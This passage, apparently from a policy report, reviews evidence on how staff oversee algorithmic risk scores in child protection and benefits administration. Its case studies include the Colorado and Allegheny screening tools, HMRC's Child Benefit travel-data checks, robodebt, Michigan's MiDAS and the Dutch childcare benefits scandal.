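Teams that saw the score chose different children to investigate at each level of risk, but did not investigate more children with high scores. Investigators found injuries on 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen a score, compared with 6% when it had not. Among the children whom teams decided not to investigate, those whose team had seen a score also went on to have fewer of the worrying hospital visits. The agency investigated none of these children, so the most likely explanation is that teams with the score were better at recognising who was safe.

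Grimon and Mills think the score helped by condensing a long and disorganised history into one number, which left the team freer to consider what the caller had said. When a score was available, the teams' notes were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to mention changes over time. Nearly all the benefit came in harder cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. These findings fit their explanation, but the trial did not test it directly. Seeing any score may have reminded people to think about the family's past, in which case a much simpler prompt might have helped too.

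The score did not noticeably shorten the meetings, where each report took about 20 minutes. The efficiency gain came from directing the same effort at better-chosen families. The tool cost about $280,000 over two years. Grimon and Mills estimate that it saved the public at least $1.25 million by keeping about 20 children out of the most severely harmed 1%. That estimate is rough because they had not planned to test this outcome and many of the children may already have suffered maltreatment.

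The teams also made better decisions without collecting new data about families, because they could already look up nearly everything the model used. The agency showed the score only in team meetings, not to the investigators who visited homes. But the project as a whole used a lot of personal data. The developers trained the model on about 500,000 past records, and the researchers needed hospital records, with names removed, to find out whether the decisions had improved. An agency may therefore have to use more sensitive data to check its decisions than to make them, although it can limit the intrusion by having separate researchers check them.

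### Black children and other groups

Without the score, teams investigated Black children much more often than other children with similar scores. The gap was widest among children in the lower half of the risk range, where Grimon and Mills estimate it at 43 percentage points in their regression, although they give 60 in their text. With the score, the gap almost disappeared. An unnecessary investigation can frighten a family and expose its private life, so this would be a gain for both fairness and privacy.

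However, the study included only 170 Black children, 3.6% of the sample. Dividing them by risk level and by whether the team saw a score leaves as few as 23 in a group, so a few families could change the result. The reduction is no longer significant when the researchers use the full range of scores, as they had planned before the trial, or when they add information on race from hospital records. Across Black children at all risk levels, the gap in investigations fell by 13 points, which is not significant either. The agency also had no record of race for 29% of the children.

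Grimon and Mills also looked at harm. In the control group, Black children, Hispanic children, girls and children in families on food stamps did worse on the hospital index than other children. The table shows how much each gap narrowed when teams had the score, and how often chance alone would produce a change that large.

| Group | Children in the group | Reduction in the gap | Probability by chance |
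|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 170 | 62% | 55% |
| Hispanic children | 816 | 82% | 16% |
| Girls | 2,452 | 80% | 10% |
| Families on food stamps | 2,977 | 55% | 17% |

None of these reductions is statistically significant. Grimon and Mills add a Bayesian analysis, which starts by treating every change from a 200% reduction to a 200% increase as equally likely, then updates on the data. There are too few data to tell whether the gaps widened for Black children, but the analysis suggests this is unlikely for every other group. So there is fair evidence that the score did not worsen most of these inequalities, but only weak evidence that it reduced them.

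### Estimating what the algorithm would have done alone

The trial could not include a group of families for whom the algorithm decided alone. The law requires social workers to investigate some reports whatever the score, and forbids them to investigate others if the allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect. Grimon and Mills therefore imagined a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores, and used the control group to estimate how those children would have fared:

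- Where the social workers and the rule agree about a child, the researchers use what actually happened.
- Where the social workers investigated and the rule would not have, they assume that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation.
- Where the rule would have investigated and the social workers did not, they subtract an assumed benefit from the harm the child actually suffered. They repeat this for benefits of many sizes.

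The second assumption favours the algorithm, because skipping a child whom the social workers investigated never makes the result worse. Social workers with the score still did slightly better than the rule if an investigation reduces harm by less than one standard deviation. That limit is generous, because it is about twice the gap between children in foster care and other children.

The difference is within the margin of error, though, so it does not establish the claim in the paper's abstract that people and the algorithm together would be more efficient than automation. A near tie under assumptions that favour the algorithm suggests, but does not prove, that the social workers contributed something. The calculation also assumes that every child benefits equally from an investigation. This may favour the algorithm further, because the agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring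 children in the previous year and another visit might have achieved little.

The rule is also a weak benchmark because it ranks children by their risk of entering foster care and does not use what the caller has just reported. The text of new reports never reached the servers that ran the model, but a current language model could read it. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how well the best available software would do.

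Grimon and Mills found that the rule, used alone, would have selected more Hispanic and low-income children for investigation than the social workers did. This finding is more reliable than those that depend on a guess about the benefits.

They also asked whether the county should have made investigation compulsory for the highest scores. In the control group, uninvestigated children who scored 20 suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the score, the figure was 0.1. This drop also narrowly misses the 5% significance threshold, but it suggests that social workers who were free to ignore the score were already finding most of the children a compulsory rule would have caught.

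### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The Colorado trial tested a score that worked as intended, but a fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed what experienced staff do when a score is wrong. In August 2016 the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, an earlier model of the same kind as Colorado's. It labelled the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. The county later discovered that a fault had given the model wrong data, often a zero where a family had a history. Most of the resulting errors were small, but some changed the label.

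De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen up to December 2017. Staff clearly paid attention to the tool. They investigated 71% of the cases that qualified for the mandatory label, up from 58% before they had the tool, while the overall share of reports they investigated stayed at about 45%.

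The staff also partly corrected for the fault. They investigated 66% of all cases that carried the label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were much better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases showing a middling score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who visited the underestimated families offered services to more than half of them, compared with 15% of the others, so the staff had evidently noticed real problems that the displayed score missed.

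By contrast, staff made little allowance for scores that were too high, except at the very top of the range. A likely reason is that a missing history is easy to spot in the file, while there is nothing specific to find when a risk is exaggerated. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not say how many of these decisions were right, because their benchmark was the score the model should have produced. That score is also only a prediction, and a family with a modest score may still need a visit because of what the caller said.

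De-Arteaga and colleagues identified several likely reasons why staff did so well, based on discussions with the county. Staff could hear the allegation and open the original records, which still showed the correct history. They had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed. People hired later may lack that skill, so oversight could be good in a system's first years and decline gradually as experienced staff leave.

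### Racial disparities in Allegheny County

Later studies of race in Allegheny seem to disagree about whether the tool or its users reduced bias. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), the researchers' summary of their own study, reports that the tool's recommendations were more racially unequal than the decisions of the staff who used it. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes the same finding as workers reducing the tool's bias by overriding its mistakes. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) credits the tool with narrowing racial gaps in investigations, case openings and removals of children from home. A journal published a revised version in July 2026.

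Both findings can be true because they rest on different comparisons. GroupLens compares staff using the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compare them with staff before the tool was introduced. If both are right, staff using the tool treated families more equally than staff or the tool would have alone. Grimon and Mills's estimates suggest the same pattern in Colorado.

These findings call for caution, partly because Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the Allegheny tool, and Vaithianathan also led the development of the Colorado one. Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) reports that an earlier evaluation was less favourable. That evaluation found no large or consistent racial differences in outcomes, and the number of children whom staff correctly decided not to investigate fell slightly. The tool also halted a decline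 in the share of reports that the county investigated, so some families may have faced an intrusion they would otherwise have avoided.

### Swiss caseworkers who ignored the advice

People who are free to override a tool are also free to ignore it. In 2005 the Swiss government tested software that advised employment caseworkers, who choose training and work programmes for unemployed people. Attendance is compulsory, and people who refuse can temporarily lose benefits. Earlier research had found that caseworkers chose programmes no better than a random draw, so there seemed to be plenty of room for improvement.

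*Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) describes a trial in which about half of the regular caseworkers in 21 offices were randomly given prediction software. For each jobseeker, the software predicted how many months of stable work would follow in the next year from each type of programme, or from none for now. In one example, it predicted 6.7 months with no programme and 2.7 with a job-search course. It marked the best options in green and the worst in red. Caseworkers received an hour's introduction and kept full discretion.

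Caseworkers with access to the system looked up its predictions for only 37% of their jobseekers, and 21 caseworkers never opened any. Excluding Geneva, where almost nobody used the system, caseworkers with access chose the top-rated option for 12% of jobseekers. Caseworkers without access, who could not see the recommendation, chose it equally often. Behncke and colleagues also estimated the effect on jobseekers whose predictions a caseworker had opened, and found no clear change in the choice of programme for them either.

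The trial therefore can't show whether the recommendations were any good. Caseworkers should reject bad advice, but these caseworkers mostly set the advice aside without looking at it. Behncke and colleagues suggest that they were overconfident, or feared losing their discretion later if the trial succeeded. Canadian employment staff had resisted a similar system because they thought it threatened their jobs. Their resistance, along with concerns about data security, stopped the project, and the agency deleted its database in 2002 without trying the system in the field.

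Swiss caseworkers may also have disagreed with the software's goal, which was stable work within a year. When researchers asked caseworkers about their main goal for low-skilled clients, about 40% named improving the client's personal situation and only 25% named a quick return to work, which the law puts first. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that staff who disagree with a system's aims may ignore its output.

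Behncke and colleagues propose paying caseworkers a bonus during a pilot if they follow the recommendations. This would show whether the advice works, but in everyday use the bonus would reward caseworkers for following advice without checking it. Behncke and colleagues also mention an American system that leaves staff much less choice. It ranks newly unemployed people by how likely they are to use up their benefits and automatically refers those at the top to employment services. In a randomised trial in Kentucky, the system shortened time on benefits by 2.2 weeks. This was a real saving, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the decisions on those claims were more correct.

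### Why some staff made good use of a score

The table compares the conditions in the three places.

| | Colorado | Allegheny | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff knew that the software did not | The new allegation | The new allegation and the correct records | The jobseeker's motivation and personality |
| What the software offered | A summary of risk | A summary of risk, with a label on the highest scores | A ranking of programmes |
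| Who decided | A team of about five | A call worker, with a supervisor for some overrides | One caseworker |
| Use of the software | Voluntary but routine | The screen showed a score for 92.5% of reports | Voluntary and rare |
| Result | Less harm to children | Partial correction of wrong scores | No change in decisions |

Extra information seems necessary but not sufficient, since the Swiss caseworkers had it too. It may also matter that staff know exactly what the software leaves out. The Colorado teams knew that the score covered only the past, so their own task was clear. Grimon and Mills suggest that agencies deliberately keep some information out of the model so that staff stay alert. This would also suit data minimisation, although the trial did not compare models with more and less data.

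The evidence for group discussion is weaker. The score seemed to narrow some inequalities more when larger teams used it, but the county did not set team sizes at random. Grimon and Mills also could not tell whether larger teams prevented more harm overall. Meeting as a team probably also made the score harder to skip, because someone in the meeting had the job of reading it out.

A 20-minute discussion among five people takes 100 minutes of work per report. At that rate, the 6,500 flags in the worked example would take nearly 11,000 hours, about 20 times as long as at five minutes each. The benefits in Colorado came almost entirely from complex cases, so an agency could reasonably keep the long discussions for those and give simple cases to a single reviewer.

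Use was voluntary in both Colorado and Switzerland, so that does not explain why one succeeded and the other failed. In Colorado, managers encouraged staff to use the tool and made checking it a fixed step in an existing meeting. The tool also saved staff from piecing together a family's history themselves, whereas the Swiss software offered a second opinion on a judgement that caseworkers believed they already made well. The practical lesson for agencies is to require staff to look at the score but let them decide whether to follow it.

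We cannot tell from three places which of these differences mattered most, because the places also differ in many other ways. Eiermann notes in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* that such studies mostly cover single jurisdictions, so it is uncertain whether their results hold elsewhere. Grimon and Mills mention one similar trial in another child protection agency, where discussions became slightly shorter. The pandemic disrupted that trial, and it could not reliably detect effects on children's health.

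### From child protection to cash benefits

The Colorado result is most relevant to choosing which benefit claims to check. A benefits agency also has too few staff to check every claim, and a score could summarise a long claim history for staff. If the score worked as well as it did in Colorado, the agency could find more errors with the same number of checks, and would check fewer people whose claims were correct.

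The Colorado evidence is much less relevant to stopping a payment. The Colorado teams decided only whether to send someone to find out more, and that visit came before any serious step, such as removing a child. If a benefits agency suspends a payment as soon as software flags it, the claimant loses money before anyone has looked into the case.

The two agencies also get new information differently. Every child protection report begins with a person describing what is happening now. A benefits flag usually comes from stored records, so the reviewer learns nothing new unless he asks. In the cleaner's case, a phone call or a payslip would give the reviewer new information, as the caller's account did in Colorado.

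The evidence from Allegheny is also less reassuring for benefits claimants than it first appears. Staff there looked at every report, including those with low scores, and were best at noticing underestimated risk. Benefits reviewers usually see only the claims the software has flagged, so the mistakes they need to catch are overestimates, which the Allegheny staff corrected least well.

Social workers and benefits reviewers also have different motives for catching mistakes. A social worker who overlooks a child in danger may have to live with the child's serious injury or death, whereas a benefits reviewer may never hear about a wrongly stopped payment, because few people appeal. The child protection studies are a real exception to the pattern behind Green's case against relying on oversight, but the staff in those studies had strong reasons to look for mistakes.

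Errors would be easier to measure in a trial at a benefits agency, because benefit law usually gives a definite answer about what a person should receive, whereas Grimon and Mills had to infer maltreatment from hospital visits. An agency could randomly require its reviewers to speak to some flagged claimants before stopping their payments, then have independent staff reinvestigate a sample from both groups. It could count wrongful stops and wrongful payments, and record how much personal information each method used.

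## Official records of benefit systems in use

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, unintentionally ran something like half of that trial. In 2024 it tested a new way of finding ineligible Child Benefit claims, and experienced staff checked payroll records before any payments stopped. In 2025 it dropped that early check and applied the method to many more people. The fullest account is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. HMRC changed other things at the same time, so the comparison is far from a controlled experiment, but it provides figures for a benefits system with and without a human check.

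### The Child Benefit pilot

Around 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit. A claimant generally has to live in the UK and be responsible for a child under 16, or for an older teenager in school or training. HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so parents who move abroad without reporting it can keep receiving the benefit for years. HMRC conservatively estimated the annual loss from these payments at £10 million to £30 million, out of £270 million in overpayments of all kinds.

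The Home Office holds travel data that can reveal some of these cases. Most of the data come from passenger details that airlines send before departure, so somebody who cancels a trip can appear to have left. The Home Office told HMRC that the data could not prove where anyone lived and were only a starting point for further enquiries.

For the pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office the names, addresses, dates of birth and National Insurance numbers of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office identified 4,262 who seemed to have been out of the country for at least 12 weeks. HMRC removed 79 for simple reasons, such as a claim that had already ended. Compliance staff then searched the payroll system for signs that the other 4,183 still worked in Britain. This took some judgement, because a company pension or a director's salary is weak evidence of where someone lives. They cleared 527 people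 without contacting them. HMRC immediately suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK.

HMRC found 61% of those 3,656 parents ineligible and judged the pilot a success. By the same count, it had stopped the payments of 1,411 parents who were entitled to them. HMRC's other Child Benefit enquiries found fraud or error in about 50% of cases, and it took the pilot's higher figure as support for suspending payments before contacting parents. The higher figure doesn't support this, because HMRC could presumably have found most of the same people a few weeks later by sending a letter and leaving the payments running.

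### What changed before the rollout

In May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff agreed two changes at a workshop. The first was to move the payroll check to the end of the process. HMRC had planned to use staff with long experience of tax credit investigations, but they were not available in time, so it hired temporary staff and decided the check was too complicated for them. The second was a new letter for anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area. It had 14 pages and more than 70 questions because HMRC needed extra facts to apply the Brexit withdrawal agreement, but HMRC also sent it to British citizens.

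The third change was unplanned. The Home Office searched five years of travel records instead of 12 months, and HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. Some parents came under suspicion over absences that ended before their child was born.

The scheme was approved by an outside body, a cross-government board that reviews data sharing of this kind. The board had good evidence from the pilot when it backed a wider rollout, but that evidence described a process that HMRC had by then decided to change. HMRC did not tell the board before final approval in July, since it considered the changes an internal matter, and the board's remit didn't cover how departments use the data once they have it. This complicates Green's proposal that agencies justify a system in writing and wait for approval. Approval protects claimants only if the agency has to seek it again when it changes the human part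 of the system as well as the software.

### What the staff reviewed, and when

HMRC says it did not automate any decision. Formally, a person took part at every stage. A member of staff suspended each payment by hand, following guidance, and staff later read whatever evidence the parent sent.

When staff suspended a payment, though, they had little evidence beyond the travel match and a few basic checks, such as whether the claimant had died or worked abroad for the government. HMRC's own payroll record was checked last. Under Wagner's criteria, these staff lacked both the qualifications and the information. The order also mattered, because a reviewer who looks at the evidence after the payment has stopped can shorten a wrongful suspension but can't prevent it.

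HMRC sent the first letters in August, at a rate of 200 to 450 a week, and began to increase the numbers sharply in mid-September. Its weekly figures imply that it had closed only about 240 of the first 2,000 enquiries by then, so it knew little about how the new process was working. Around mid-October, the volume of calls showed that something was wrong. HMRC opened 5,240 more enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, its highest weekly total, and stopped opening them at the end of the month.

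By then it had suspended 23,794 claims. The claimants included parents who had cancelled a holiday, and parents who had flown out and come home by ferry or train, journeys that flight data does not cover. About 800 of the claimants lived in Northern Ireland, where people often fly out of the UK and return through the Republic of Ireland, over a land border with no passenger records.

To get their money back, parents had to produce return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary of medical records from their doctor. Some described these demands as intrusive and distressing. For many parents, checking a payroll record would have settled the question without these documents.

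HMRC then fixed the process fairly quickly. It trained the temporary staff to do a simpler payroll check after all, and by mid-November this had restored 5,327 payments automatically. It also let parents confirm by phone that they lived in the UK instead of sending documents, and gave everyone four more weeks to reply. The original staffing problem looks less serious than HMRC had thought, since the simpler check took only a few weeks to introduce in the middle of a crisis.

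### How many parents were entitled to their money

The table gives the outcomes as they stood in April 2026.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Found eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Still open | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Eligible parents whose payments stopped | 1,411 (34%) | 14,156 (59%) |

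Published figures for the share of eligible claimants among parents whose payments were suspended range from 59% to 71%. The 59% figure is the most complete because HMRC had closed nearly every case by the time it was calculated. It includes both parents cleared by the payroll check and those who proved their eligibility in another way. A National Audit Office press notice gives a figure of "over 8000" eligible claimants, which seems to leave out the 5,327 cleared by the payroll check.

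The 71% probably reflects when the cases were counted. HMRC settled the easy cases first. By the end of December, it had closed 93% of the enquiries that went in the parent's favour but only 10% of those that went against, so it had found the parent eligible in about 94% of closed cases. That share fell to about 64% by the end of February, so it would have passed 71% at some point in between.

The 63% figure is harder to interpret. Vanakkam London's *ஆயிரக்கணக்கான பெற்றோரின் Child Benefit நிறுத்தம்* (2026), a Tamil-language news report from January, describes it as the share of some 24,000 people who turned out to be still living in the UK. That would be about 15,000 people, slightly more than the number HMRC had confirmed as eligible three months later. Some of these UK residents may have been ineligible for another reason, or HMRC may have revised its early results.

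Even the final figure is uncertain. Parents could confirm their eligibility by phone without proof, so a few of the 14,156 may have moved away. HMRC thinks this is the main reason it found fewer ineligible claims than in the pilot. But HMRC also ended the claims of parents who did not reply, so some of the 9,010 parents it counted as ineligible may have missed a letter or given up on a 14-page form. In 507 of the cases still open, HMRC had first decided against the parent and then reopened the case at the parent's request.

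The table also suggests that the missing payroll check was only part of the problem. If HMRC had kept the check at the start, it would not have stopped payments to the 5,327 parents whom the check later cleared. It would still have stopped payments to the other 8,829 parents, who make up 62% of those whose payments were wrongly stopped.

### Savings, and the change to asking first

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, against an initial forecast of £128 million for the year. It had expected to find 20,475 ineligible claims but now counts about 9,500. The saving per claim is about £6,300 in both cases, so the whole shortfall comes from finding fewer ineligible claims. If HMRC had matched the pilot's success rate, it would have found roughly 12,800. The lower success rate therefore explains about 30% of the shortfall, and the early halt explains most of the rest.

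These gross savings exclude the cost of correcting the errors, which HMRC had not calculated by June 2026, and the cost of handling more than 22,500 phone calls. They also exclude the parents' losses. HMRC restored their payments but could not say how long, on average, they had gone without the money, because it did not keep the data. It had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. HMRC regards the low number of complaints as a good sign, but parents may not have wanted to go through a complaints procedure after spending weeks proving where they lived.

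HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026. Parents now have a month to answer before it suspends payments, and those who don't answer have another month before it makes a final decision. The payroll check is again at the start of the process. HMRC also excludes parents in Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, absences before the child's birth, and people whom its own records show to be eligible under an international agreement. It asks parents for two kinds of evidence instead of four, but it uses more travel data, because the Home Office has added ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys to the flight data.

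If HMRC had kept paying everyone for four more weeks in 2025 while it waited for replies, it would have avoided most of the 14,156 wrongful stops, though parents who missed the letter would still have lost money. At the current rates of £27.05 a week for a first child and £17.90 for each further child, the 9,010 ineligible families would have received about £1 million extra if each had one child, or £1.6 million if each had two. Either amount is less than 3% of the savings, and HMRC could have tried to recover it.

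Caution has a larger effect on speed. HMRC limited the restart to 50 new cases a week, with a separate team checking how each one was handled, and raised the limit to 100 in late April. Its five-year forecast of £366 million assumes about 75,000 ineligible claims. To find the rest of them by 2030 at the pilot's success rate, HMRC would have to open around 500 cases a week. It expects to speed up and has left the forecast broadly unchanged, so the main test of the new process will come when it stops checking every case twice.

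### Robodebt

Australia's robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, also replaced a check by experienced staff with a demand that claimants prove the agency wrong. Compliance officers had previously checked mismatches between tax and benefit records one at a time, and could ask an employer for payslips. The new system wrote to people and asked them to explain the mismatch online. If they didn't reply, or could no longer find payslips from years before, it divided their annual income evenly across the year.

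Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would calculate that she had failed to report A$1,000 for every fortnight on benefits and would charge her a debt. A payslip or a phone call to her employer would clear her.

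The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, considered the removal of people at the outset a key factor in the harm. Later versions of the scheme involved staff more, but this did not end the harm, and the scheme kept using averaged income until November 2019. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told the commission that she had warned senior managers in 2017 about errors that staff could see, such as a single employer counted twice under slightly different names. Staff like her knew enough to correct such errors, but the scheme gave them little authority to do so.

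Even a careful reviewer could not have made the averaging lawful. The commission found that lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow the averaging. Tribunal members later ruled against averaged debts in individual cases. An appeal would have led to a public ruling, but the government did not appeal and kept charging other people in the same way.

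### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, software that looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. It averaged wages over a quarter. When it found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire that asked, in effect, whether they had deliberately lied. Claimants had ten days to answer, and the questionnaire often went to an online account they had stopped using when they found work. If they didn't answer, the software recorded the mismatch as fraud. The claimant then had to repay the money plus a penalty of four times the amount, and the agency could take both from wages and tax refunds.

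Michigan's records are unusually informative because the agency later reviewed its fraud findings and separated them by whether a person had taken part. It found that 85% of the 40,195 findings made by software alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had some part.

The error rate was 44% where a person was involved, about half the rate where no one was. This is some of the most direct evidence available that people can catch a benefit system's mistakes, but the cases weren't assigned at random, and staff may have received those with more evidence of fraud. An error rate of 44% is still terrible for accusations of dishonesty. The agency wrongly accused nearly 10,000 people of fraud after an employee had been involved in their cases.

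A wrong fraud finding also differs from wrongly stopping benefits. Some of these claimants may have been overpaid because of an honest mistake, and would have owed money without having lied. Whether someone meant to deceive is a judgement about the past, and Huq would not base such judgements on statistical evidence about other people. A mismatch between two records can't establish intent. Since 2017, state law has required an employee to examine the facts before the agency finds fraud.

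### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a machine-learning model to score applications for childcare and housing benefits, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The officials knew that the model had rated an application as high-risk, but not why, so they had to search the whole application for something wrong.

Officials who search a complicated childcare file for mistakes will often find one, such as a missing signature or a parent who paid slightly less than her required share of the fees. The authorities then applied an "all or nothing" reading of the law and demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could run to tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading for years, until October 2019. Many of these demands were therefore correct under the law as the courts then read it, and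 a more careful reviewer would have confirmed them.

The model was also discriminatory. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the model had used whether an applicant held Dutch nationality as a risk indicator, and ruled this unlawful. An official who didn't know what had raised a score could not have noticed this.

Fraud teams, rather than the model, caused much of the harm in the scandal. When they suspected a childcare agency, they stopped the benefits of the parents who used it, often with no evidence against the individual parent. The National Ombudsman described 232 such families in 2017. The parliamentary committee that investigated the affair in 2020 called it an unprecedented injustice and criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts, who between them had written, applied and upheld the rules.

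### Redress, and what an inquiry can establish

| | People affected | Redress |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 433,000 people, charged A$1.76 billion unlawfully | About A$750 million in refunds, A$112 million in a first settlement, and A$475 million more agreed in September 2025 |
| Michigan | About 44,000 wrong fraud findings | About US$21 million in refunds, and a US$20 million settlement agreed in 2022 |
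| Netherlands | More than 40,000 parents recognised as victims by 2025 | At least €30,000 for each recognised parent, with many cases still unresolved |

Each government took years to pay, and correcting the errors required far more information than the original reviewers had used. Nearly 70,000 Dutch parents applied for redress. Officials then had to reconstruct each case from old files, which was slow and required reading about the family's finances again. HMRC's month of waiting seems minor by comparison.

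Inquiries are good at finding out how a system failed, because they can obtain internal emails and some can compel officials to give evidence. Accuracy statistics would not have revealed the 2014 legal advice about robodebt, or the workshop at which HMRC moved its payroll check. The four failures also call for different remedies. HMRC's staff needed the payroll record before they acted, Taylor needed the authority to correct the errors she saw, the Dutch officials needed to know the reason for the flag and to have a less harsh rule to apply, and most of the Michigan cases needed a person to be involved at all.

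Inquiries are poor evidence of how often such systems fail, because governments order them when something has gone badly wrong. HMRC's other Child Benefit enquiries find nothing wrong about half the time, and its tax credit enquiries found nothing wrong about 60% of the time, which is as bad as the rollout that led to an investigation. HMRC says it also suspended payments immediately in similar small-scale exercises, which may have wrongly stopped many payments without anyone outside the department hearing about it. It is equally possible that dozens of agencies use data matching without serious harm, which would not prompt an inquiry either.

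An inquiry such as a royal commission also has no control group. It can count the people a system wronged, but it can't show how many would have been wronged by caseworkers with the same budget. The Colorado trial could answer that kind of question.

Routine audits avoid some of this selection, because they happen every year whether or not there is a scandal. They still depend on how an agency classifies errors. When Universal Credit claimants wrongly declare income from another benefit, DWP sometimes records the overpayment as the claimant's error, even though it pays the other benefit itself and has the figure on file. The head of Britain's National Audit Office has objected to this since 2018–19, and repeats in its *Report on Accounts* (2026) that these are official errors. Across the benefits measured that year, failure to take account of other benefits led to £62 million in overpayments.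 The classification affects the remedy, because an agency that blames claimants will send them more reminders when it could check its own records.

### Universal Credit reviews

DWP's Targeted Case Reviews are a large, ongoing programme that has not yet been the subject of an inquiry. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) expect millions of claimants to be reviewed, and question whether DWP can keep the process fair when similar programmes in other countries have failed badly.

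The reviews are in some respects the opposite of HMRC's first rollout. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), an agent looks through the claim and may phone the claimant if there are concerns about her welfare or whether she will understand the process. The claimant then has two weeks to send evidence. The agent reads it, prepares questions and interviews her by phone. Payments normally continue during the review, and DWP suspends them only if she misses the deadline. Each agent completed about 1.07 reviews a day in 2024–25, so a review takes most of a working day, compared with five minutes for the careless reviewer in the worked example.

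DWP spent around £358 million on the programme over three years and completed about 1.15 million reviews, at a cost of roughly £310 each. It estimates that these reviews saved either £581 million or £1,168 million. The lower estimate counts only money that would have been paid out by March 2025, while the higher one adds overpayments that DWP assumes would have continued after that. For each pound spent, the reviews saved about £1.60 by the lower estimate and £3.30 by the higher one.

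DWP has also split the reviewer's job in two. By January 2025, a contractor called TP employed about 2,600 of the agents. They may not decide a person's entitlement, so they pass any case that needs a decision to DWP staff, who have not spoken to the claimant when they receive it. This may work well if the official reads the evidence and calls the claimant when something is unclear. If the official only confirms the agent's conclusion, that is rubber-stamping, just as it would be with a conclusion produced by software. DWP's assurance that a member of staff always makes the decision is true in both cases.

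### Where the 21% comes from

DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) reports that 243,600 of 1,149,940 reviews up to March 2025 (21%) found something incorrect. IBTimes UK attributes the 21% figure to the Administrative Fairness Lab, but it almost certainly comes from DWP's statistics.

The remaining 906,340 reviews found nothing wrong. The 21% also includes underpayments, so some of the claimants in it gained money. It counts errors of any cause and is not a measure of fraud. And it is an average over three years in which the rate fell steadily:

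| Year | Reviews | Share with an error | DWP's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 24,180 | 32% | 34% |
| 2023–24 | 202,130 | 24% | 25% |
| 2024–25 | 923,630 | 20% | 24% |

One would expect a fall like this if DWP reviewed the most suspicious claims first, or if agents became less thorough as the programme grew. The statistics can't distinguish between these two explanations.

The reviews' poor results against DWP's random sample, where 24% of claims had errors, are weaker evidence against the targeting than they first appear. DWP told the National Audit Office that the random sample counts any error of 10p or more, whereas the reviews look for larger ones. If many of the errors in the sample were trivial, the targeting could be better than random at finding larger errors. DWP could easily settle this by using the cases it already selects at random for Targeted Case Review. The same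 agents check them by the same methods, so their results would be a much fairer benchmark.

Overpayments of Universal Credit fell from 9.7% of spending in 2024–25 to 8.5% in 2025–26, according to the National Audit Office. Most of the drop came from less fraud over earnings, such as undeclared self-employment income. The reviews may have contributed, but nobody has separated their effect from that of other checks.

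### A model that chooses whom to review

Until recently, DWP chose claims for review with simple rules and some random selection. It is now testing a machine-learning model to do this. According to IBTimes UK, some of the model's criteria will stay secret to protect the integrity of the benefit system.

DWP has used a similar model since May 2022 for people who ask for an advance on their first Universal Credit payment. DWP pauses the payment, typically for one day, while a caseworker looks at the request. DWP found that the model was about three times as good as random selection at identifying fraud. That ratio doesn't show how many flags are wrong. If 5% of randomly selected requests were fraudulent, 85% of the requests flagged by a model three times as good would still not be fraudulent.

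Neither the Dutch officials nor the DWP caseworkers who check these advances knew why a case had reached them. But the Dutch officials knew that the model had rated every case they saw as high-risk, so the flag itself was a reason for suspicion. DWP's caseworkers can't tell whether the model chose a particular request, because DWP mixes in control cases and hides the scores. The mix also lets DWP evaluate the model by comparing how often caseworkers find fraud in the requests the model chose and in the control cases.

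That comparison showed that the model flagged requests from people aged 45 and over, and from non-UK nationals, more often than the confirmed fraud in those groups justified. DWP kept using the model and promised to improve it. DWP could not test for most other kinds of discrimination because too few claimants had answered its voluntary questions about characteristics such as race and disability. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, which draws on internal documents, also reports disparities by relationship status and reported illness across this model and several pilot tools.

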